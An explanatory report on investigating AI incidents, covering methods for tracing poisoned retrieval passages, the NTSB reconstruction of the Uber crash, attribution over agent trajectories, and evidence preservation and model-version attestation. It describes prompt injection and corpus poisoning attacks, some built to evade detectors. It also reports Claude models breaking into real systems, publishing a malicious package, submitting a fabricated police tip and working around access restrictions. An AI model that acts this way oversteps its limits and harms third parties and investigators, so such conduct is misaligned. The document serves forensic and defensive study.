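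Duplicates like these need not be part of an attack, since websites often copy from one another. They make removing one passage at a time much less accurate. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted five false passages for each question, and most of these could produce the false answer alone. The retriever supplied 50 passages, and each method had to name five suspects. When a method removed one passage at a time, only 24% to 34% of its suspects were planted passages, depending on the dataset. *CUE-R* (2026) similarly reports that removing two passages that supported an answer did far more damage than removing either one.

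### Removing passages in combination

ContextCite applies LIME to passages or sentences. It keeps or deletes each one with equal probability and gives every combination the same weight, however much of the prompt is missing. It then fits the linear model to the log-odds of the original answer, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit. A penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few passages.

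The penalty reduces the number of combinations that need testing. In one example, 32 were enough to explain a statement based on a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang's team also tested the method on planted instructions, which it ranked first more than 95% of the time.

The method has more trouble when several passages make the same claim. If we ignore the log-odds and the penalty, it gives each passage in the two-passage example a score of ½. With five passages, each sufficient alone, a given passage makes a difference only when the other four are absent. That happens in one in 16 random combinations, so its score falls to 1/16, while its Shapley value is 1/5. With ten such passages, the score and the Shapley value are 1/512 and 1/10, respectively. This may partly explain why ContextCite did less well in the test with five planted passages, where 74% to 83% of its suspects were correct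 even with 500 combinations.

TracLLM uses Shapley values but avoids calculating one for every passage:

1. Split the passages in half repeatedly until there are more groups than suspects to be named. With 200 passages and five suspects, this gives eight groups of 25.
2. Estimate a Shapley value for each group, treating the group as one feature.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores, split each in two, and score the new groups.
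4. Stop when each remaining group is a single passage.

The calculation never involves more than ten groups at a time. Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search will find all the responsible passages if each is enough to produce the false answer on its own, or if all of them are needed, as long as the investigator asks for at least as many passages as are responsible. The proof assumes exact Shapley values, which the program only estimates. It also doesn't cover mixtures, such as two passages that produce the answer only together and a third that produces it alone.

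Two adjustments improve TracLLM's ranking of passages, but they also mean that its scores can't be read as shares of the answer. The program averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions, and it takes the highest score from three attribution methods. In the two-passage example, keeping only the larger contribution would give each passage a score of 1, for a total of 2. The scores can still help an investigator decide which passages to examine.

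### Using attention weights

Repeated removal is slow, so *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) uses attention weights, which the model already computes. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. The method runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model and averages the attention from the answer to each token in the passages. A passage's score is the average for its five highest-scoring tokens, because most of the other tokens contribute only noise.

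Duplicates are a problem here too, because passages with the same claim split the attention between them. The program therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. If two of 50 passages are planted, a sample that includes one will omit the other about 61% of the time.

In a rerun of the test with five planted passages, using the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, the methods compared as follows:

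| Method | Suspects that were planted | Seconds per answer | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage | 24–34% | 19–33 | Answer probabilities |
| Show one passage alone | 74–87% | about 2 | Answer probabilities |
| ContextCite, 500 combinations | 74–83% | 102–180 | Answer probabilities |
| Shapley values by sampling | 71–82% | 108–152 | Answer probabilities |
| TracLLM | 78–89% | 96–144 | Answer probabilities |
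| AttnTrace | 89–96% | 6–9 | White-box |

The first column of figures is precision, the share of named passages that were planted. Recall, the share of planted passages that the method named, was almost identical because there were five named passages and five planted ones.

Showing the model one passage at a time takes little compute, and it is accurate in this test because each planted passage was usually enough on its own to produce the false answer. When Wang, Zou and colleagues planted two passages that worked only together, this method's recall was 36%, compared with 91% for TracLLM. AttnTrace later reached 99% on the same kind of attack.

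With one planted passage per question, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, but each list had five passages, so at least four of them were not planted. An investigator doesn't know how many passages somebody planted, so even a very good search produces a list of passages to test, and most of them may have had nothing to do with the answer.

AttnTrace needs white-box access, which the office won't have if it rents a closed model. The AttnTrace paper works around this by giving the closed model's prompt and answer to Llama and reading Llama's attention weights. With three planted passages per question, recall was between 93% and 100% for six closed models, including 97% for GPT-5. An opposing expert could object that the scores describe Llama's computation, not GPT-5's. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that simple attention scores worked nearly as well as ContextCite on one model and poorly on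 another.

A test on the original model, GPT-5, resolves much of this objection. The model gave the attacker's answer to 42% of the questions before the researchers deleted the five suspect documents and to 4% afterward, the same as without an attack.

Even when the planted text was optimised to produce the false answer while attracting little attention, AttnTrace ranked it first every time the attack succeeded. That test used only one model, one dataset and one planted passage. When an instruction was scattered over four passages, a list of five suspects had a precision of 78% to 84% and a recall of 77% to 87%.

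### Searching the whole store

The methods so far examine only the passages in the prompt. An operator who wants to clean up after an attack also needs to find planted passages that the retriever didn't select this time. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from a user's report of a false answer:

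1. Retrieve the five passages most similar to the question.
2. Give each passage separately to a language model acting as a judge, along with the question and the false answer. The judge has to decide whether the passage would lead to that answer, regardless of whether it is true.
3. Set aside the passages that the judge flags, and retrieve again. Stop when five passages have passed.

The investigator needs the whole document store and permission to query the retriever and a judge, but no access to either model's internals. The researchers tested three attacks on three datasets, with 50 false answers for each combination. The judge classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the passages correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. Accuracy was at least 96.4% against two attacks designed by someone who knew how the judge worked.

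A judge that sees one passage at a time has trouble identifying passages that produce an answer only when combined. Wang, Geng and colleagues report that RAGForensics did about as well as AttnTrace on standard attacks but poorly when the instruction was scattered across passages.

RAGForensics has had at least two successors. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin. The method first goes down the list of similar passages in small batches, checking whether each batch reproduces the false answer. It then scores the passages on their similarity to the question, their relation to the answer and their influence on a substitute model. A clustering program uses these scores to divide the passages into poisoned and benign. As with Patcher, the split can produce a suspicious group even if nobody planted anything.

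The other successor, RAGCharacter, also searches within passages. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, point out that a passage may be accurate apart from one sentence. Their program masks one passage at a time in the recorded prompt and reruns the model. Within the passage that most affects the answer, it does the same with sentences and then phrases, then narrows the most influential phrase to a few words. It needs only query access to the model, and it limits each round to five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases.

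If the false answer persists after the program masks one passage, as it would in the two-passage example, the program leaves that mask in place and starts another round. By default it stops after three rounds, so if five passages were each sufficient to produce the answer, two could still be producing it at the end.

### Causing an answer and agreeing with it

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. The flood-relief office could easily confuse the two.

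Suppose the prompt also contains a news report from last year that correctly gives that year's deadline as 30 April. If deleting the planted passages but keeping the report corrects the answer, the report was not enough to produce the false answer by itself. A judge like the one in RAGForensics might still flag the report because its wording matches the false answer.

A search for documents that agree with the answer could also miss the one that caused it. Suppose nobody planted anything, and a page on the office's own website states that applicants in the river district have 30 days longer than everyone else. If the model applied the extension to all applicants, it would add 30 days to 31 March and answer 30 April. The page doesn't support that answer, but it caused the error, and deleting it would change the answer.

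RAGForensics's low rate of false alarms is weak evidence about this problem, because attackers made up the false answers in its tests and genuine passages would rarely have repeated them. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more directly. Its program, TRACE, uses gradients to look for words that have a strong influence in several retrieved passages at once, and raises an alarm before the model answers. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics, and took 1 to 9 seconds per question instead of 5 to 17.

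At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. When at least three honest passages supported the same correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. Only 17 questions met that condition, but an increase is to be expected, because TRACE detects agreement among influential passages and honest sources often agree.

Cui and Liu's accuracy figures also largely measure agreement. RAGCharacter reports two pieces of text: one that contains the words of the false answer, and one whose removal stops the model from giving it. The published scores are for the first. They averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on one dataset and 0.69 to 0.96 on the other, where 1 means a perfect match with the planted claim. These scores show that the program can locate a false claim precisely, but not how often it correctly identifies the words that caused the answer.

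They also cover only cases in which the model repeated a planted answer. GPT-5-mini did so for 3% to 10% of the questions and usually declined to answer.

Asking the model to cite its sources is an even weaker method. Wang, Zou and colleagues found that 77% to 88% of the passages GPT-4o cited were planted, but the figure fell to between 37% and 55% when the planted passages were also written to influence the citations.

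### What the office must have kept

None of this works unless the office can reconstruct what the model received. Cui and Liu's system logs five things whenever it answers a question:

- the question
- the ranked list of retrieved passages, with an identifier for each
- the passages that actually went into the prompt
- the complete prompt and the answer
- the position of each passage in the prompt

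The office should keep the text of the passages as well as their identifiers if somebody can edit or delete the passages later. It should also record the model's version and settings so that reruns can use the same ones. To search the store, it needs a dated copy of both the store and the retriever. RAGForensics removes passages as it runs, so an investigator should run it on a copy.

Deleting a passage from the recorded prompt is also a different test from deleting it from the store. If the office deletes a planted passage from the store and asks the question again, the retriever replaces it with the next passage on its list. That passage may give the correct date, so the new answer may be right because of the replacement rather than the deletion. Deleting the passage from the recorded prompt avoids this confusion because the other passages stay fixed.

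The same problem affects a test that Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose for whether an attack occurred. They remove every passage that RAGForensics has flagged and ask the question again. If the false answer returns, they conclude that the error was not due to an attack. But the answer could also return because RAGForensics missed one copy that was enough to produce it. Asking the question with no passages would help distinguish the two explanations.

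When RAGForensics searches the store, it may flag a passage in a later round that, according to the prompt log, was never in the original prompt. The office has good reason to remove that passage, but the passage cannot have caused the answer the applicant received.

### Who wrote the passage, and why

If the removal tests are clear and the office has found the two passages, it knows what produced the answer, but not whether anyone intended it. Wang, Zou and colleagues recall an incident in which Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue in pizza sauce. The source was a Reddit comment written as a joke, which Google's system had retrieved as advice. TracLLM can trace such an answer to the comment, but that would not show that the commenter meant to mislead anyone.

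The equal Shapley values don't imply equal responsibility either. An attacker may have posted one passage on a forum, and a volunteer may have copied the date onto a community website in good faith. The model received the same false date from both, so each scores ½. The wording may not reveal which passage was planted, because the attacks in these experiments often used a language model to write the text.

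The office needs the store's import records and the websites' edit histories to find out where the passages came from. These may show that the forum post appeared first and that the volunteer's page linked to it. If a passage was uploaded through the office's own upload page, the import records may name an employee's account, and the office would then have to establish who was using it.

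## Incidents that unfold over many decisions

The flood-relief assistant gave one answer from one prompt, so its office could delete passages and see how the answer changed. Other failures develop over a series of decisions. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and then repeatedly changed how it classified her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on case HWY18MH010.

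### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The system located objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk. The system logged the following:

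| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
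| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Audible alert, plan to slow gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour because it was approaching a planned right turn, but someone with only the speed log might have thought it was braking for her.

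The system predicted an object's path from its classification and its previous positions. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the previous positions, so it treated a person walking across the road as a new object with no known movement. If a classification lasted, the system assigned the object a goal typical of its class, which for vehicles and bicycles was to travel along their lane. The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

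The braking rules made the delay worse. Because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, the system waited one second whenever avoiding a collision required harder braking than its limits allowed. It used that second to check the hazard and look for another path, but did not alert the operator when the second began. If it still could not avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded the alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

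The logged speeds and braking limits show roughly when it became too late for the car to stop in time. The system could decelerate at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its deceleration by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At 44.6 mph, the car would need about 42 metres to stop: 26 while its braking built up and another 16 at full braking. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, so it could still have stopped. When the system predicted 1.4 seconds later that she would be in the car's path, the car was about 22 metres away, too close to stop in time.

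### From the log to the people

The driving log could not show why the operator failed to intervene. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators report unusual events. The tablet's log recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. According to a video service's records, her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. The phone was out of view of the camera inside the car, but the footage showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it.

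Police later put an officer with a bicycle at the edge of the road, and another officer could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Other documents showed that Uber had put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. Managers could review video of the operators but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

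The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off, because the design disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

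The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The agency determines cause but does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Still, its findings cover much of what a court would need to know about the people involved, and they came from logs, design documents, policies and interviews. Staeves and colleagues likewise found that paperwork made up most of the AI-related evidence in the case file.

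### What attribution could have added

Feature attribution might have explained why the system reclassified the object. If Uber had preserved the classifier and its sensor data, an investigator could have compared the attribution scores for "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds with those for "unknown object" at 1.5 seconds. The scores might have shown, for example, that the first classification depended on laser reflections from the wheels and that these had since weakened.

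Attributions of the classifier's answers would not have revealed the rule that discarded the woman's previous positions, because that rule was in the software that used those answers and was not part of the classifier's input. An attribution of the predicted path would also have missed the rule if the investigator scored only the information that remained. To measure the effect of the missing positions, the investigator would have to suspect that they matter, restore them and rerun the software.

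Uber ran a broader test of this kind. It simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her. This result does not show which change made the difference. After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's previous positions, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and phased out the one-second delay. Simulating all eight combinations of these three changes would show which changes were enough on their own, and a Shapley calculation could divide the improvement among them.

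### When an agent's output becomes its next input

A language-model agent carries out a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. The actions are often calls to tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. The complete sequence of states, actions and results is called the agent's trajectory.

An airline customer with two bookings might ask an agent to cancel the second. The agent looks up both correctly, but at step 4 it writes a note that swaps the booking numbers, and at step 9 it cancels the wrong booking. Attribution may correctly trace the cancellation to the note, but the investigator then has to explain why the agent wrote the note that way. Each explanation may lead to an earlier output. If an investigator had to trace five such links and had a 90% chance of getting each one right, the whole chain would be right only 59% of the time.

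*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. This can happen without a crash or an error message. The investigator therefore needs to know which step to explain before choosing which parts of its input to score.

### Stable rankings and failed runs

In *From Features to Actions* (February 2026), Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues compared feature attribution with the analysis of execution traces, which are logs of an agent's actions and their results. They began with an ordinary classification task, identifying IT jobs from online advertisements, and checked whether small changes to an advertisement changed the ranking of its most important words. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

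The correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression based on word frequencies, which is a very simple model, but only 0.61 for a small neural network. The correlation measures stability, not faithfulness, since a method can give the same wrong ranking every time.

For agents, the researchers used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-search tasks. GPT-5 judged the trace of each run without information about whether the run had succeeded. It marked six kinds of violation, including choosing the wrong tool, making an invalid tool call and losing track of the task's state. An investigator could then look up the steps behind a mark.

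In the airline tasks, the judge found state-tracking errors in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. The sample was small, and the reported numbers are slightly inconsistent. The percentages match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful runs, but elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes.

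Many violations did not affect the outcome. The judge found poor error recovery in 68% of failed airline runs and 68% of successful ones, and invalid tool use was more common in the successful runs. In the web tasks, it found wrong tool choices in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. The researchers call this a decisive failure mode, but even if tool choice had no effect, there would be a 29% chance that both successful runs were free of such errors.

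Chaduvula and colleagues tested attribution on agents indirectly. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that regression. Following the user's intent (0.47), state tracking (0.42) and valid tool use (0.42) scored highest. SHAP could not locate the error in a particular run because the marks did not record when anything happened.

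The experiment supports the conclusion that attribution over a summary of a run cannot diagnose what went wrong in the run. It doesn't test whether attribution can explain a single action from the text the agent had just read. The alternative also needs more testing, because the researchers did not compare the judge's marks with human diagnoses of where each run went wrong.

Even so, their practical proposal is sensible. They want every explanation to come with its supporting evidence and a check on its reliability, such as a replay of the run. An agent's stated reasons would be part of that evidence, but an investigator should compare them with what the agent did, as the NTSB compared the operator's account with the tablet's log.

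### Finding the step that committed the agent

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) applies attribution to individual actions. The method is based on the observation that an auditor may have several questions about one action. When an agent cancels a booking, for example, the auditor may ask which policy allowed it or where the booking number came from, and the answers may be in different steps.

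For each question, the method looks for a source, the step at which the relevant information or commitment first took effect. It also looks for the later steps that carried this forward to the action. The ranking works as follows:

1. Turn the question into an alternative action that lacks the part being asked about. If the question is where a booking number came from, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number.
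2. Give a small open model the recorded history and ask it to choose between the real action and the alternative, labelled A and B. Measure how strongly it prefers the real one, then swap the labels and average the two results.
3. Calculate how sensitive this preference is to each token in the history, and give extra weight to tokens related to the question.
4. Combine the token scores for each step and rank the steps.

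If $J$ is the preference, $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$, and $R_i$ is the token's similarity to the question, the token's score is

$$w_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \right\rVert_1 \exp(R_i/\tau).$$

Smaller values of the setting $\tau$ give the question more influence. A step's score is the sum of its token scores divided by the square root of the number of tokens, which keeps long steps from ranking first just because they are long.

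The complete system uses three small models. If they all rank the same step first, the system treats that step as the source. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses from the steps that any of them ranked in its top three. The system doesn't need access to the agent's own model, so an investigator who has only the logs can use it.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about recorded runs and reported the main results on 1,041 of them. The best general-purpose model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the trajectory and named the source directly:

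| Question | Attribution system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure affected the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The overall four-point difference is much less informative than the rows above it. An investigator could sensibly use the attribution system to find a governing policy and Claude to trace a value. The comparison left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which might change that advice.

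The weakness with values is serious for forensic work. In 73% of its errors on those questions, the attribution system picked a later mention of the value instead of the step that introduced it. In one run, an agent found a customer's ZIP code at step 12 and reused it at step 17, and the system picked step 17. If the ZIP code had been wrong, the investigator would have started looking five steps too late. The system also recovered the full set of intermediate steps for only 30% of the questions.

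Even people can disagree about which step an action came from. A language model proposed the benchmark's answers and human reviewers checked them. For 246 of the 1,396 answers, at least one reviewer flagged another step as a plausible source, and the reviewers settled on one answer by discussion. A witness asked to name the source in such a case should mention the other candidate.

The scores are also weak evidence of what happened inside the agent's model. In a test with an open model as the agent, some small models that reproduced the agent's actions less often were better at locating the sources. So the method finds steps in the record that relate to the action, which is closer to the flood-relief office's search for agreeing documents than to a test of what caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn that their chains do not establish causes inside the model or assign responsibility to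 people.

Locating the mistake in a failed run is harder still. The Who&When benchmark tests whether a model can identify which agent in a team caused a failure, and at which step. Given the entire log, GPT-4o named the right agent just over half the time. It named the right step in 13.5% of automatically generated cases and 3.5% of hand-crafted ones, below the 19.1% and 4.2% expected from random guessing. Liu and colleagues' method raised step accuracy to only 23.8% and 15.5%.

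### Restarting the run

Repeated runs can provide evidence that a single log cannot. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes FAMAS, which runs the same task many times and scores agents and actions by how suspicious they are. An action that appears in nine of ten failed runs and one of ten successful ones is worth investigating, but it may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. For example, an agent that apologises whenever a booking fails will apologise mostly in failed runs.

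Other tools in the survey use past cases. ErrorProbe stores individual verified diagnoses, while CORRECT condenses recurring failures into general patterns. Investigators can use both to decide what to look for, but similarity to a past case is weak evidence about a new failure.

A direct test is to restart the agent partway through. In the airline example, the investigator could keep the log up to the end of step 3 and let the agent continue 20 times, then do the same from the end of step 4. If the agent cancels the right booking in 15 of the first 20 runs and 3 of the second 20, step 4 was the main cause of the failure. Because the agent's choices vary from run to run, each success rate could easily be off by ten percentage points, but a drop from 75% to 15% is too large to attribute to chance.

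The three successes show that the agent could still recover after the bad note, perhaps by looking up the bookings again, so the failure may have become certain only at step 9. As in the Uber crash, the step that started the trouble can come long before the last chance to prevent the harm, and different people may be responsible for each.

A fair restart uses the same model version, instructions and tools. If the action was harmful, the tools should be simulated so that repeated restarts don't cause real harm, such as cancelling a customer's booking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found that simulation can complicate the result.

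### A false tip and a misconfigured test

In an earlier set of incidents, Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic found four cases by searching its transcripts, which are logs of what a model read, wrote and did. Wrongly flagging even one in every 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts would produce about 48,000 false alarms.

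Anthropic traced the cases to a misconfiguration. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to SecurityWeek, 15 third parties installed it, and the model used it to enter a real security company's systems. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

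Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation and ran it with two newer models. These models took harmful actions less often, and did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. That statement was true in the recreation but would have been false in the original incident, where the model may have had clues that the internet was real. The recreation therefore changed one of the conditions an investigator would most want to keep fixed, and Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world.

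On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude on real websites. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that some of these were government sites. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and one page was about the murder and contained a police form for tips.

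Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes much of Anthropic's account. The evidence included the task instructions, the contents of the webpage and the text Claude submitted. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic pointed to a gap in the instructions. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but not from filling in a form and sending it. The gap explains why no explicit rule stopped the submission, but not why Claude invented a witness. It is also a weaker explanation for other cases in the same disclosure, in which Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

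Attribution could help with parts of the tip. Removing the street's name from the recorded page should show whether the page supplied that detail. The supposed sighting has no matching source on the page, so an investigator would have to treat it as the model's own invention. But attribution scores for the existing instructions can't measure the effect of a missing one. The investigator could test that effect by adding a ban on submitting forms and rerunning the task on a copy of the page, but someone would first have to think of the missing instruction, as with the pedestrian's deleted positions.

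The police had flagged the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Because the two months include reporting, detection alone may have taken less time. Public disclosure came 83 days after the submission. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

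### What the agent leaves behind

An investigator can restart a run or check an agent's account of its behavior only if somebody has kept the right records. Chaduvula and colleagues propose keeping the user's request, everything the agent observed at each step, the arguments and results of its tool calls, any documents it retrieved, and the changes to its memory or plan. The records should also include the instructions, model version and settings, as well as a copy of each webpage as the agent received it, because the live page may change.

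Some agents shorten their history when it becomes too long for the model. The investigator then needs the shortened text as well as the full log, because a fact in the log may have been missing from the model's input when it acted. This would resemble the Uber system's loss of the pedestrian's previous positions.

A transcript also shows what the model wrote, which may differ from what the recipient got. Staeves and colleagues note that a deployed model sits inside a larger system that can check its inputs and process its outputs. If that system altered the text of a form before sending it, the form would not match the transcript. The recipient's copy is valuable, whatever logs the law requires a developer to keep, because the developer doesn't control it. In Philadelphia, the police had their own copy of the tip, with its date and text. In Tempe, the streaming records likewise came from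 a company that had no stake in the crash.

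## When the examiner cannot open the model

The Philadelphia police could read the false tip in their own files, but they had to rely on Anthropic to learn how Claude came to write it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun examine the same dependence in a hypothetical case where a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product.

### One incident, three investigations

Besides its language model and document store, the assistant has records of past conversations and a tool for carrying out transactions, which policy checks are supposed to guard. The steering could come from poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document, a model update or prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the model reads. The unauthorised transaction could also point to weak checks on the tool. The model's provider, the advisory firm and a regulator each investigate:

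| | Provider (white-box) | Firm (grey-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can collect | Weights, fine-tuning data, training configuration | Prompts, client histories, logs, document store, records of tool calls and policy checks | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preserves | Signed copies of the weights and data | A frozen copy of the document store and timestamped logs | Transcripts and the version names it was given |
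| Concludes | Poisoned fine-tuning examples are linked to the steering | The suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce it, and the policy checks ran as configured | The harmful advice was systematic, but its source is unknown |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade confidence in these findings as high, medium or low according to how much each party could examine, without accounting for what each party has to gain. If the firm had supplied the fine-tuning examples, for instance, the provider's finding would shift much of the blame to the firm, its customer, which would have no way to check it.

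The provider's method is also less certain than a grade of "high" suggests. Training-data attribution scores training examples instead of parts of an input, and for large models the scores are approximate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat them as indicators, not proof of cause. A more direct test would be to repeat the fine-tuning without the suspicious examples and see whether the steering stops.

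*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a way for a party with little computing power to check such scores. The number of times the checker must retrain the model grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, but doesn't depend on the dataset's size. Halving the permitted error therefore requires about four times as much retraining. A regulator with the training data might manage this for a small model, but hardly for a large language model.

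The firm's finding about its policy checks doesn't clear the firm either. If the checks ran as configured and an unauthorised transaction still went through, the configuration may have been too permissive.

### Collecting what disappears first

Digital investigators follow an order of volatility, which means that they collect the evidence that will disappear soonest first. On an ordinary computer, they start with the processor's state and memory and end with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems, starting with the shortest-lived evidence:

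1. the memory of the chips running the model, which may be overwritten during a single request
2. the complete prompt as the model received it, including retrieved documents
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the memory of the host computer and the agent software
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the document store
7. saved records of the agent's actions and memory
8. the model's weights and checkpoints
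9. the training data and records of how the developer built the model

The top three items are usually lost unless somebody was already recording them. In the financial case, the steering went on for weeks, so most of the early prompts will survive only if the firm logged them. The firm will want to delete the suspicious document quickly to protect its clients, but it should copy the whole store first.

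The evidence at the bottom of the list lasts longest and often explains the most, but it usually stays with the provider. Whoever first notices the harm may therefore be unable to get the evidence needed to establish its cause. The EU's AI Act should help with the logs, because it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to report serious incidents. But it doesn't define a way to prove which version of a model produced a logged answer.

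The list ranks evidence by how quickly it decays, but an investigator can lose access to evidence that still exists. Even if the provider keeps a checkpoint for years, a regulator that can only query the live service loses access to that model when the provider replaces it. That regulator should send its test questions at once, even though the weights are eighth on the list.

### After a silent update

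When the regulator in the story acts, it learns that the provider has already updated the model. Suppose the assistant recommended the fraudulent product in 60 of 100 reported conversations. The regulator sends the same 100 questions to the updated assistant, which recommends the product twice.

The update may have removed a fault in the model, but the firm may also have deleted a document or changed the assistant's instructions, and either could explain the drop. Even if the assistant still recommended the product 58 times, the regulator would have shown a fault in the current version, not what caused the advice clients received from the old one. Even a faithful attribution of the new model's answers would have the same weakness.

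Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. A version name is not enough, because the provider can change what runs under it.

A provider could publish a hash of its weights and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. The provider could then attach to every answer a signed record containing this hash, the time, and hashes of the prompt and the answer. *AEX* (2026) describes a protocol that would add part of this to existing language-model services by signing the link between a client's request and the response. A client could use such a signature to prove that a transcript is genuine.

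The signature would not prove that the declared model produced the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt comes from "the party whose cheating we want to detect". Special hardware can attest to which software it runs, but the investigator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

In Song's alternative, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, numerical formats and hidden prompts. The commitment keeps them secret but prevents the provider from changing them unnoticed. After the model answers, the provider computes a proof that the answer came from a computation consistent with the committed model. The proof covers a random sample of the computation, which keeps the amount of work manageable.

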